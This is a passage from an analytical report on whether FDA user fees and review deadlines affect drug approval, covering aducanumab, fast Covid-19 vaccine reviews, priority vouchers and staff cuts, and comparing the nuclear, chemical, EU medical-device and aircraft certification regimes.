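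In 2002, nearly 400 FDA drug reviewers answered the Inspector General's survey, and 18 per cent said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approval, despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. The survey did not record whether the pressure came from deadlines, a company or managers who honestly disagreed. No comparable survey exists from before 1992, so nobody knows whether fees made the problem worse.

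The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sent a questionnaire to 5,918 FDA scientists in 2006. Of the 997 who replied, 18 per cent said somebody had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or change information or conclusions in a scientific document. About 60 per cent knew of cases in which commercial interests had improperly changed an FDA decision or tried to, and 61 per cent knew of improper interference by political appointees.

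Scientists with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. If none of those who stayed silent had received such a request, the 18 per cent would fall to about 3 per cent, which is still more than 180 people. The survey covered the whole agency, including staff who work on food and other products, so it is weak evidence about drug review in particular. The answers also suggest that the scientists saw politicians as at least as much of a problem as companies.

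Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) traced the FDA's cancer and blood-disease reviewers from 2001 to 2010 and found that 15 of the 26 who left later worked or consulted for drug companies. Because industry salaries are higher, this would be expected even if every reviewer had been scrupulous. Showing capture would require evidence that these reviewers treated their future employers' drugs more leniently than their colleagues did. Bien and Prasad did not test for this, but economists have found a similar pattern at the US patent office, where examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Fees may even slow departures to industry by paying for better salaries.

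### Why a fee may not buy an approval

Defenders of the program point out that the fee does not depend on the outcome of the review, which rebuts the crude charge that the agency sells approvals. But years of negotiating goals and holding thousands of meetings with companies might still lead officials to see them as customers to satisfy.

If the FDA did see companies that way, it would presumably decline few of their drugs. FDA researchers led by Leonard Sacks (2014) followed 302 drugs with new active ingredients that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012, all under the fee program. The agency approved half in the first review cycle and 222 in the end, so about a quarter had not been approved. However, an approval rate cannot show whether the standard has slipped, because companies that expected an easier review might submit weaker drugs, leaving the rate unchanged.

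In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues that the FDA's authority comes from its standing with many audiences, including doctors, scientists, Congress, the courts and drug companies. Officials protect that standing because a drug that kills people after approval can damage it for years, which gives them a reason to resist capture. Steven Grossman, the consultant, says in BioSpace that companies also value the FDA's credibility. An FDA approval helps to sell a drug around the world only as long as people trust it. But this interest gives the public limited protection, because each company would prefer an exception for its own drug even though the industry as a whole gains from a strict agency.

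Concern for its reputation can also push the agency towards approval, because it worries about what desperate patients will think of it as well as future victims of side effects. Carpenter found in an earlier study, *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), that the FDA approved drugs faster when they treated diseases with wealthy patient organisations and heavy press coverage.

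### Aducanumab

The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is the hardest recent case for the FDA's defenders. Biogen designed it to clear amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with the disease. In March 2019 the company stopped two large, identical trials because an interim analysis predicted that both would fail. Later data showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 per cent less than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In the other trial, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than the placebo group. About four in ten patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, which doctors usually found on scans.

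Biogen applied for approval in 2020. The FDA's reviewers disagreed with one another, and its statistician argued against the drug. In November the agency asked a committee of outside experts whether it was reasonable to treat the positive trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab. It used accelerated approval, a route for serious diseases that allows approval based on a surrogate measure, here the removal of amyloid, and requires the company to run another trial afterwards. FDA officials had told the committee that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate, so its members had never debated the basis of the decision. Three of them resigned in protest, including Kesselheim, so one of the program's leading critics was also a participant in the dispute.

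Dependence on fees does not explain this decision well. Biogen's application fee was about $2.9 million. The company first priced the drug at $56,000 a year, so treating 53 patients for a year would have brought in enough to cover the fee. Biogen pressed for approval because of the market for the drug, and it would have pressed just as hard if taxpayers had paid for the review. The EMA, which gets a larger share of its money from industry than the FDA does, refused the drug in December 2021. That same month, advisers to Japan's regulator asked for more data. Experts appointed by the member states make the EMA's recommendations, though, and that may help protect it from industry pressure.

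The deadline may have played a part. The FDA extended the original goal date by three months, then approved the drug on the last day. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that the agency had assessed the drug for nine months under the ordinary standard, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks of review. With more time, it could have taken the new basis for approval back to the committee. But the FDA could also have met the deadline by declining approval in a complete response letter, so the deadline can explain why the decision was hasty but not why the agency chose to approve.

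Close contact between the agency and the company is a better explanation. The investigators counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, and found that the agency had not kept proper records of some of them. FDA staff and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the outside experts, which gave more prominence to the case for the drug than to the statistician's objections. The investigators called the process "rife with irregularities". Fees pay for frequent meetings and the commitment letters encourage them, so the program may have made close contact seem normal. But the FDA meets with the makers of nearly every drug, including those it rejects, and its collaboration with Biogen went well beyond what the letters require.

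The FDA also faced pressures unrelated to fees. Around six million Americans had Alzheimer's disease, and the agency had not approved a new type of treatment since 2003. The Alzheimer's Association, a large patient charity that took some donations from Biogen, campaigned for approval. Some officials also sincerely believed that clearing amyloid would help patients. Later trials of two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, showed a modest slowing of decline, which makes that belief more plausible than it was in 2021 but doesn't fix the flaws in the evidence for aducanumab. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, refused to pay for aducanumab outside clinical trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024.

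A publicly funded FDA would have had the same officials and faced the same patients and company, and Congress could have given it the same power to approve drugs based on a surrogate measure. Fees probably contributed to the timing and to the habit of working closely with companies, but patients' demands and officials' confidence in the amyloid theory contributed more to the decision to overrule the outside experts.

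## How fast can a drug review go, and what slows it?

The FDA can decide on a product in about three weeks if it has prepared for months, moved staff from other work and can apply a lower legal standard. Under the ordinary standard it has sometimes taken only two or three months, usually because reviewers saw much of the data before the application was complete. Losing staff slows reviews, although the agency's figures show less harm from the upheavals of 2025 and 2026 than the early press counts did. Trials take years, so even a very fast review saves only a small part of the time a new drug needs.

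### Three weeks for a Covid-19 vaccine

The best-documented fast review is that of the vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. In 2020 the FDA gave it an emergency use authorization, which lets people use an unapproved product during a declared emergency. The health secretary took the first legal step on 4 February 2020, according to the FDA's authorization letter (FDA, 2020).

| Date in 2020 | Step |
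|---|---|
| 27 July | Pfizer starts its main trial |
| 14 August | Pfizer and the FDA meet about the factory data the agency will need |
| 14 October | Pfizer asks the FDA to clear the brand name Comirnaty |
| 22 October | The FDA's vaccine advisory committee discusses Covid-19 vaccines in general |
| 18 November | Pfizer reports that the vaccine was 95 per cent effective |
| 20 November | Pfizer requests authorization |
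| 10 December | The committee votes 17 to 4 in favour |
| 11 December | The FDA authorizes the vaccine for people aged 16 and over |

The FDA's review of Pfizer's COVID vaccine took 21 days, partly because it included a public committee meeting that had to be scheduled in advance. On the day Pfizer applied, the FDA set the meeting for 10 December (Oakes, 2020, *Pfizer files EUA for COVID vaccine; FDA sets adcomm for 10 December*). Federal rules normally require 15 days' notice, so a review that consults outside experts in public is unlikely to take less than two weeks unless the agency announces the meeting before the application arrives. FDA staff had finished a 53-page analysis by the day before the meeting (FDAnews, *Pfizer’s Vaccine Meets EUA Thresholds, Could Be Authorized This Weekend*).

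Preparation probably saved the most time. The FDA had told developers in two guidance documents which data it would examine, as Commissioner Stephen Hahn explained in a briefing transcribed by Rev (2020). It wanted a vaccine to be at least 50 per cent effective, with at least two months of follow-up after the last dose for half of the participants. When the application arrived, Pfizer and the agency had little left to argue about. They had also discussed the factory data three months earlier, according to Pfizer's *Correspondence Regarding Meetings* (2023), a log of its contacts with the FDA. The agency cleared the brand name on the day Pfizer applied, 37 days after the request, compared with its usual goal of 180 days for a name submitted during trials.

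The legal standard was also lower. Ordinary approval requires "substantial evidence" that a product works. Emergency authorization requires only that the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and that no adequate approved alternative exists. The FDA asked for much more than that minimum, and the evidence was strong. Among the trial's roughly 44,000 participants, 8 who received the vaccine fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 162 who received a placebo. The lower standard mostly let the agency act before it had longer follow-up and a full review of manufacturing.

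Pfizer later sought ordinary approval for the same vaccine. It completed the application on 18 May 2021, and the FDA approved it on 23 August, 97 days later. The usual schedule for a priority product is eight months. The 97 days are a better guide than the 21 days to how fast a full review can go, though the reviewers already knew the product and had seen much of the data.

The FDA also reviewed the vaccine ahead of other products. Its *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* names separate reviewers for the clinical data, toxicology, statistics and manufacturing, so several people could work at once. Some other companies waited longer as a result. The FDA warned companies in 2020 that the pandemic might keep it from meeting its usual goals, and missed goal dates became common again after more than a decade in which the agency was rarely late, according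 to Citeline's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal*. Covid-19 explained only some of those delays.

The FDA could do more than one such review at a time. Moderna applied on 30 November and received its authorization 18 days later. But the two vaccines used similar technology and their makers had run similar trials, so reviewers could probably reuse much of what they had learned. Reviewing two similar vaccines in about three weeks each therefore does not show that the FDA could work as fast on the 129 original applications, mostly for unrelated drugs, that it received in fiscal 2024.

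### Reading data before the application arrives

Reviewers can also start early outside an emergency. Under rolling review, a company with a promising drug for a serious disease sends finished sections of its application one by one. The FDA may read them as they come, but the review clock starts only when the last section arrives.

Real-time oncology review, which the FDA began in 2018, does the same for cancer trials. The company sends the main results and data tables soon after it closes the trial's database, before it has written the full reports. The first approval under the scheme, a new use for the breast cancer drug Kisqali, came less than a month after the formal submission.

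Both arrangements make a review look shorter than it was, because the clock doesn't count the early reading. How much sooner approval comes depends on which section arrives early. Suppose one team needs three months to review the factory data while another needs four months to review the trial results. If the factory data arrive six months early, the decision still comes four months after the application is complete, because reviewers still need four months for the trial results. If reviewers also see the trial tables two months before the company finishes writing, the decision comes two months sooner. Sending the factory data early can still help by giving the company time to fix a fault that would otherwise lead to a complete response letter.

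The cancer scheme's results probably overstate how much it speeds up reviews. The FDA picked drugs with large benefits and simple trial designs, and it would have reviewed many of them quickly anyway.

### National priority vouchers

In June 2025 Commissioner Marty Makary announced a much broader attempt to speed up reviews. A company with a national priority voucher would get a decision one to two months after completing its application, instead of the usual ten to twelve. Companies cannot sell these vouchers, unlike the older priority vouchers. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five grounds for awarding one: a public health crisis, an innovative therapy, a large unmet medical need, moving production to the United States, and affordability.

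The target leaves out part of the process. The company must send its factory data and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application. The FDA then planned to take 14 to 21 days to check that the file was complete, and 30 to 60 days to review it. The total is about 104 to 141 days from the first documents. The ordinary review team writes a recommendation and discusses it with a council of senior officials. The FDA centre responsible for the product then makes the decision.

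The FDA awarded 22 vouchers between October 2025 and May 2026. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, listed the first seven approvals in its comments to the agency. The table includes those seven and two more from the FDA's list, with the days calculated the same way.

| Product | Voucher | Approval | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentin XR, an antibiotic | 16 October 2025 | 9 December 2025 | 54 |
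| Hernexeos, for lung cancer | 6 November 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 112 |
| Tecvayli with a second drug, for myeloma | 15 December 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 80 |
| Wegovy at a higher dose, for obesity | 6 November 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 133 |
| Foundayo, for obesity | 6 November 2025 | 1 April 2026 | 146 |
| Otarmeni, for genetic hearing loss | 16 October 2025 | 23 April 2026 | 189 |
| Bizengri, for bile duct cancer | 5 May 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 3 |
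| Casgevy for young children, for sickle cell disease | 6 November 2025 | 1 July 2026 | 237 |
| Lipfendra, for high cholesterol | 19 December 2025 | 17 July 2026 | 210 |

The median is 133 days, but these figures all count from the award of the voucher, not from the start of review. When the vouchers were awarded, some companies had not yet applied for approval and others were almost through review. Reviewers must have nearly finished with Bizengri before it got its voucher. CSPI (2026) asked the FDA to publish the time from filing to approval, which would show how long the reviews took. In March 2026, *This Week at FDA* (Eglovitch, 2026) also reported questions about Makary's claims for the program's speed.

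Reuters found that the voucher program had brought some approvals forward by eight months or more, according to Boursorama's *Selon certaines sources, la FDA américaine aurait mis en suspens le programme*. The voucher itself may have saved less time, because at least nine of the 22 products were already in another expedited or special program, and two of them, Hernexeos and Tecvayli, had also gone through real-time oncology review.

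By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 and rejected one, and the other nine were still in the program. It rejected bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, after objecting in February to the surrogate measure that its maker, Disc Medicine, had relied on. A voucher did not guarantee approval, but it took up staff. CSPI cites press reports that the dermatology reviewers had to work only on bitopertin and still asked for more time.

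The main legal objection is that no statute sets up the program. Congress created the older priority vouchers and defined who qualifies for them. For this program, the FDA published its selection criteria in January 2026, after it had chosen 18 of the 22 products. CSPI could find no stated reason for 13 of the awards, and ten went to products of companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. The FDA has always had some freedom to decide which applications to review first, so choosing an order is probably lawful in itself. Basing that order on price or factory location is harder to defend, because Congress told the agency to judge safety and effectiveness. The FDA replies that voucher drugs must meet the same standards as any other drug.

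Critics also doubt that a council can check complex data in the time allowed. Its members might receive background material only three to five days before they met, and they met one to two weeks before the target date. CSPI cites a study in which drugs from the FDA's expedited programs had a 38 per cent higher rate of later safety changes to their labels. This is weak evidence against vouchers, because those programs cover sicker patients and often accept smaller trials, which could explain the extra label changes.

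In November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the program, according to BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The agency had awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, and the council had stopped meeting. An FDA spokesperson said work under the program was continuing. The council did not review the two latest approvals, which suggests that reviewers could finish without it. The remaining products may return to reviews of 10 to 12 months, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026).

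### Staff cuts, a shutdown and new leaders

In spring 2025 the FDA lost thousands of staff to layoffs, buyouts and early retirement. The government said it had spared drug reviewers, but some were covering for departed managers while doing their own work without support staff, according to press accounts collected in FDA Law Blog's *Reports Document FDA Review Delays* (2025).

Estimates of how often the FDA met its deadlines in 2025 differ. RBC Capital Markets, a bank, found that the FDA missed 11 per cent of its goal dates in the third quarter and that approvals fell from about 87 per cent of decisions to 73 per cent. PharmaVoice (2025) later applied the 11 per cent figure to the whole year, although Becker's Hospital Review had tied it to that quarter. Endpoints News, a trade outlet, examined all 53 new drugs and biologics approved in 2025 and found that the FDA had met nearly all of its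 deadlines, according to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026).

Endpoints and RBC can both be right. A list of approvals leaves out drugs that the FDA has declined or not yet decided on, so Endpoints would miss many of the late cases. RBC's 11 per cent could come from only three or four late decisions if the FDA made about 30 decisions that quarter.

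The FDA's official figures fit the calmer account better. The agency met its deadline for 96 per cent of the original applications from fiscal 2024, most of which came due in 2025. By the end of September 2025, it had decided 39 of the fiscal 2025 applications on time and one late, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. It was below target on two of its ten review goals for that year, in each case because of a single late decision. It also kept up with requests for factory changes that need prior approval, though it received 33 per cent more of them than its average for the previous five years.

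About three quarters of the fiscal 2025 applications in these figures were still under review when the FDA compiled them, and the agency counts a decision as on time if it meets an extended goal date. For example, the FDA was due to decide on Stealth BioTherapeutics' elamipretide, for a rare genetic disease, by 29 January 2025. It extended the date to 29 April to review new data and then missed that too, according to Gibson Dunn's *Missed PDUFA Targets*. The staff cuts might explain the second delay, but they did not start the problem. The first delay came before them, and Pink Sheet had also noted a "swell" of missed goal dates in 2024.

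During the government shutdown of 1 October to 12 November 2025, the FDA could not accept new applications that owed a fee, because it cannot collect a year's fees without an appropriations act. Unspent fees from earlier years paid for reviewers to keep working on the files they already had.

The pause delayed applications without reducing their number. The FDA's *FY 2026 Real Time Report* lists 49 new applications for October to December 2025 and 41 for the next three months. The *FY 2025 Real Time Report* lists 157 for the whole fiscal year, or about 39 a quarter. If all 49 came after the government reopened, the FDA received seven a week for seven weeks, compared with its usual three or so. Some applications owe no fee and could have arrived during the shutdown, so the real rush was milder. A standard application submitted that November for a drug with a new active ingredient had a goal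 date in November 2026, so any late decisions from the rush will appear only in later reports.

The FDA's output in 2026 was mixed. It approved 59 applications in the first half of fiscal 2026, about 17 per cent below half of the previous year's total. In the first six months of calendar 2026 it made 79 decisions, down from 85 a year earlier, but approved 26 novel drugs, up from 19, according to BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026). Consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace that such counts lag behind events, and that the early 2025 total may be high because staff hurried to finish work before they left. The agency was still short of staff in November 2026, with more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, 2026).

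Leadership turnover also made it harder for companies to know what evidence the FDA would accept. Vinay Prasad, who ran the biologics centre, left at the end of April 2026, and Makary followed in mid-May. By the middle of the year, the drug and biologics centres each had an acting director who was the sixth person in the post since January 2025. In February the FDA refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine because it objected to the vaccine the company had used for comparison, then accepted an adjusted application a few days later, according to BioSpace's *7 FDA decisions to watch for in Q3* (2026). Goal dates do not capture this uncertainty, which may lead a company to run the wrong trial.

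### Time spent reading evidence and time spent producing it

For drugs like Ansaid, the painkiller that spent 79 months at the FDA, companies ran trials for an average of about seven years before applying. A twelve-month standard review would bring the total to 96 months, and a two-month review would bring it to 86, about 10 per cent less. If the company needs a new trial after a complete response letter, it can easily lose more time than a voucher would save.

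Under Makary and Prasad, the FDA insisted on a new trial of uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease, in which some patients would have sham surgery. After they left, the agency agreed that three years of data from an early trial could support an application, according to BioSpace's *Through flux and fluidity, FDA keeps coming back to rare disease* (2026). Skipping the new trial could save years, far more than any faster review, but patients and doctors would know less about whether the treatment works.

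Pfizer also produced the evidence for its Covid-19 vaccine unusually fast, requesting authorization only 116 days after its main trial began. Cases accumulated quickly because so many people were catching the virus, and Pfizer overlapped stages of testing that companies usually run in sequence. A trial of a drug for a slowly progressing disease can't go this fast, because researchers have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

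The FDA can also shorten the trials by requiring less evidence before approval. In February 2026 its leaders made one clinical trial the default requirement instead of two. They said this would cut costs and bring drugs to market sooner, and denied that it would weaken safety. But companies often run their two main trials at the same time, so dropping one may save more money than time. Dropping a trial also leaves more questions for studies after approval, and KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* found hundreds of those studies behind schedule. When the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021, it ordered a safety study of 300 patients. By autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21, and the agency had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

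## What happened when other approval bodies used fees, deadlines or outside reviewers?

Other approval bodies have had mixed results with the tools the FDA uses. The US nuclear regulator recently ruled on a new type of reactor five months ahead of its original schedule. At the agency that reviews new chemicals, about nine in ten open applications are past the legal deadline. Two other systems rely on reviewers outside the government. In Europe, private firms certify medical devices, and manufacturers usually wait more than a year for certification. In the US, aircraft makers' own employees do many of the safety checks on new airliners. Congressional investigators partly blamed that arrangement for two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

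### Nuclear reactors

Nobody may build or run a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose own staff review the applications. The law requires the agency to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, apart from the cost of some exempt activities. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the budget at $971.5 million and the amount to recover at $818.8 million.

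Applicants pay for reviews by the hour, but hourly charges, which also cover inspections, bring in only $188.2 million, or 23 per cent of the total. The other 77 per cent comes from annual fees on existing licence holders. Most of that comes from the owners of the 95 operating power reactors, who owe $5,554,000 per reactor. PDUFA fees are split similarly between applications and products already on sale.

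To set the hourly rate, the NRC divides most of its budget by the hours its reviewers and inspectors are expected to work:

($361.3 million direct pay + $115.3 million program support + $312.3 million agency support) ÷ 2,343,090 hours = $337

More than half of the rate therefore pays for overheads. The rate also rises when staff leave. Between fiscal 2025 and 2026 the costs in the formula fell by 3.3 per cent, but the hours fell by 8.7 per cent, mainly because of resignations, so the rate rose from $318 to $337.

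The NRC bills by the hour, but slow reviews do not increase its income, because annual fees make up whatever the hourly fees fail to raise. A slow review does cost the applicant more, and the applicant cannot know the final bill in advance.

Congress and the White House have both tried to change this. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 created a lower rate for companies that apply to build advanced reactors. The rate is $154 an hour and covers only the direct pay of reactor staff. A 20,000-hour review would cost the company about $3.1 million instead of $6.7 million, and taxpayers would cover the difference. The act also required the NRC to strengthen its workforce and update its procedures. By the end of November 2025 the agency had completed 30 of the 36 actions on its list, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors.

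An earlier law had made the NRC publish schedules for its reviews, but they were not binding. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It told the agency to replace the schedules with fixed deadlines of 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one could keep running. To enforce the deadlines, the order told the agency to cap the hourly fees it could charge for each review.

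The NRC introduced the caps first and left the deadlines to a later rule. For applications it accepts from 1 October 2026, it tells the applicant the maximum fee when the review begins. It can raise the cap only if the applicant causes a substantial delay or a large amount of extra work that a diligent company could have avoided. If a review costs more than the cap for any other reason, the NRC must finish it without charging the excess to the applicant or to other licence holders. The agency did not say outright who would pay the excess, but it pointed to taxpayer-funded activities that the law exempts from fees.

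Some commenters on the rule feared that staff would avoid difficult work that might exceed a cap, or that applicants would have a reason to delay. The NRC replied that caps would push staff to find serious safety problems early. Nobody can yet check these predictions. A cap puts more pressure on the agency than anything in PDUFA, since the FDA keeps the whole fee when it misses a goal date.

The best recent evidence on speed is the NRC's review of TerraPower's March 2024 application to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*, the NRC accepted the application in May 2024 and aimed to decide by August 2026. In July 2025, two months after the executive order, it moved the target up to the end of 2025. It missed that target but approved the permit on 4 March 2026, five months ahead of the original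 one.

The decision took 22 months from acceptance, four more than the order would allow. The staff finished their safety review in December 2025, 11 per cent under budget, according to the Department of Energy's *NRC Issues Construction Permit for TerraPower's Natrium Advanced Reactor*. The permit covers only construction, so TerraPower must still apply for a licence to operate the plant.

The years of talks between TerraPower and the agency before the application, and political pressure after the executive order, are better explanations for this result than the fee caps or the lower hourly rate, which could not have caused it. The caps did not exist yet, and the lower rate took effect only in October 2025, when the safety review was nearly over.

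The NRC also had few other new reactors to review. Its quarterly report on timeliness lists no completed licensing actions for new reactors in five of the eight quarters from April 2024 to March 2026, even though TerraPower got its permit in one of those five. The agency probably counted the case as complete when the staff finished their safety evaluation in December. If so, its timeliness figures leave out the last few months of an applicant's wait.

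Routine work has sped up too. The NRC says a new approach to licence renewals has greatly reduced the staff hours each one needs. This makes sense because the reviews cover similar questions at similar plants.

Meanwhile the agency is losing reviewers. The number of staff working directly on reviews and inspections was due to fall by about 121 in fiscal 2026, to 1,582. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts from the agency, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them.

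The NRC hopes to save time by letting applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects and by putting legal challenges to a licence on fixed schedules. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the most complex cases will usually follow an 18-month schedule and simpler ones a 12-month schedule. The new hearing rules apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026. They matter because even if the staff finish a review on time, the applicant could still have to wait for the hearing to end.

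### New chemicals

A company that wants to make or import a new industrial chemical must first notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has 90 days to review it. The agency may extend the review once by another 90 days. Chemicals made in quantities of up to 10,000 kilograms a year can qualify for a 30-day review.

Until 2016, a company could start selling a new chemical if the EPA raised no objection within 90 days, according to *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, a legal article on the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the law behind these reviews. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* explains that the agency made a formal risk finding on only about 20 per cent of the chemicals and dropped the other 80 per cent from review. A staff shortage could not create much of a queue under this system, because chemicals the agency had no time to study went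 on sale anyway.

In 2016 Congress required the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before it could go on sale. The agency says this increased its workload about fivefold. The deadline stayed at 90 days, but a company now had to keep waiting if the EPA missed it. This made the process true premarket approval, so a shortage of reviewers now caused a backlog instead of letting chemicals through unexamined.

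The same law allowed larger fees. Since 2018 the EPA has charged most companies $16,000 or more for a full notice, compared with $2,500 before, and in 2024 it raised the fee to $37,000. The FDA's application fee is more than 120 times as high. The EPA's fees can cover at most about a quarter of the cost of reviewing notices and related work, so it depends on Congress for the rest.

The backlog has lasted for years. It stood at 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, down from 584 in January, according to a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). At that rate the EPA would need about 18 years to clear it. The American Chemistry Council (2026), which represents manufacturers, counted 446 full notices under review in January. Of these, 409 had been open for more than 90 days and 307 for more than a year, far beyond even the extended limit.

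The association wants faster reviews, so it has a reason to stress the delays. Its figures also cover only open cases, which overstates the share of all applications that end up late, because slow cases stay open longer. Some companies cause part of their own wait because they have to send missing data or are still negotiating restrictions on how customers may use the chemical. Even so, hundreds of cases more than a year old are hard to explain by slow companies alone, and the law firm expects the EPA to keep missing its deadlines for the rest of 2026.

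The EPA's backlog is no longer growing much, so the agency is roughly keeping up with new submissions, but it lacks the spare capacity to clear old cases. It has made some progress on small-quantity chemicals by having existing staff give preliminary decisions on notices that had waited many months. This approach has limits because it takes reviewers away from new notices.

If the EPA misses the deadline, the law requires it to refund the fee, unless the company caused the delay. But companies often agree to pause the review period, partly because an agency that runs out of time can impose restrictions based on whatever data it has. The $37,000 refund is also small compared with the sales a company loses while it waits, and it takes money from an office that is short of funds.

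### Medical devices in Europe

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies check medical devices, except for simple, low-risk ones such as bandages. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and needs its certificate before selling the device. National authorities decide which companies may do this work and supervise them.

The weakness of this system became obvious in 2010, when French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with a cheap silicone gel unapproved for medical use. Several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP implants. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified the company's quality system. Its auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and PIP hid the gel before they arrived. The auditors never inspected the implants or the business records that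 would have revealed the gel purchases.

The founder of PIP went to prison for fraud. TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it and that the rules did not require it to look for fraud. In 2017 the EU's highest court agreed that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but said they must act on signs of trouble. A Paris court later found TÜV Rheinland negligent. A firm that depends on manufacturers for its income has little reason to make more checks than the law requires. But the case does not prove that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP because PIP was a paying customer, since a public inspector who announced every visit might have missed the gel too.

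The EU responded in 2017 with a stricter regulation, which took effect in May 2021. Notified bodies must now test samples and make unannounced visits at least once every five years, and the same lead auditor should not check a manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Manufacturers need better clinical evidence. They may not apply to two bodies at once, and they must disclose earlier refusals, which makes it harder to find a lenient body.

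The regulation also required every notified body to reapply for permission to work, so capacity shrank as the work grew. Only 18 had qualified by 2020, according to *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the bodies' own association. There are now 53, according to a survey for the European Commission by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026). Capacity has grown less than the number of bodies, because most of them are small. Of Team-NB's 41 members, 33 had each issued fewer than 300 certificates by the end of 2025, while two had each issued more than 1,000.

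By November 2022, more than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire, as McCarty (2022) reported in *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing*. Manufacturers had until May 2024 to replace them. Because hospitals risked losing devices they relied on, the EU extended the deadline in 2023 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, provided the manufacturer had applied for a new certificate in time. This avoided shortages, but it let devices that had passed only the older, weaker checks stay on sale for years longer.

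The queue has barely shortened since. By February 2025, manufacturers had submitted 28,489 applications under the new regulation and received 12,177 certificates, according to ECA Academy's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. By October the totals were 33,175 and 17,549, according to Chen (2026), a consultant who cites a Commission survey. The gap shrank by about 700 in eight months, from 16,312 to 15,626. It includes applications that the bodies refused or the manufacturers withdrew, so the true backlog is smaller.

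Team-NB's member bodies issued 5,565 certificates in 2024 and 5,161 in 2025, a drop of about 7 per cent. RAPS reports that the total number of certificates held by their clients doubled in 2024 but grew by only 45 per cent in 2025. The growth rate fell mostly because the total was already twice as large. The bodies seem to have reached a limit of a little over 5,000 certificates a year, even though many customers are waiting and willing to pay.

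Certification usually takes more than a year. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that 60 per cent of notified bodies take 13 to 18 months on average to issue a certificate covering both the product and the manufacturer's quality system, and 29 per cent take 19 to 24 months. The manufacturer accounts for 58 per cent of that time. Incomplete files are the most common reason for refusal, so hiring more reviewers would remove only part of the delay.

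Europe had no maximum times for these reviews until 2026. *EU MDR & IVDR Update*, a guide by the consultancy I3CGlobal, lists the new limits as 30 days to review the application and sign a contract, 120 days for the audit, 90 days to review the technical file and 20 days to issue the certificate. If the steps after the contract run one after another, they can take up to 230 days, or about seven and a half months.

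The new limits may change less than they appear to. If they exclude time spent waiting for the manufacturer, they cover only the notified body's 42 per cent of the process. For a certificate that takes 13 to 18 months, that share is about five and a half to seven and a half months, already within the limit. Only the slower bodies would have to speed up, and the new limits don't provide them with more staff.

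Manufacturers have responded to the stricter system by offering fewer products. RAPS cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of device companies said they had cut their range in the EU. Some of the devices they dropped may have been poor, but a company will also drop a good product if it sells too little to justify the cost of a new certificate.

### Airliners and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it, but it has long delegated much of the checking to the manufacturer. The FAA authorises the company to appoint some of its own employees to confirm on the agency's behalf that parts of the design meet the rules (Eno Center for Transportation, *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*). These employees stay on the company's payroll.

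Congress encouraged the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Delegation spares the agency from hiring specialists in every part of an airliner and relies on the manufacturer's engineers, who know the design best. Public money funds the FAA's own work, and the agency charges American manufacturers no fee to certify a design.

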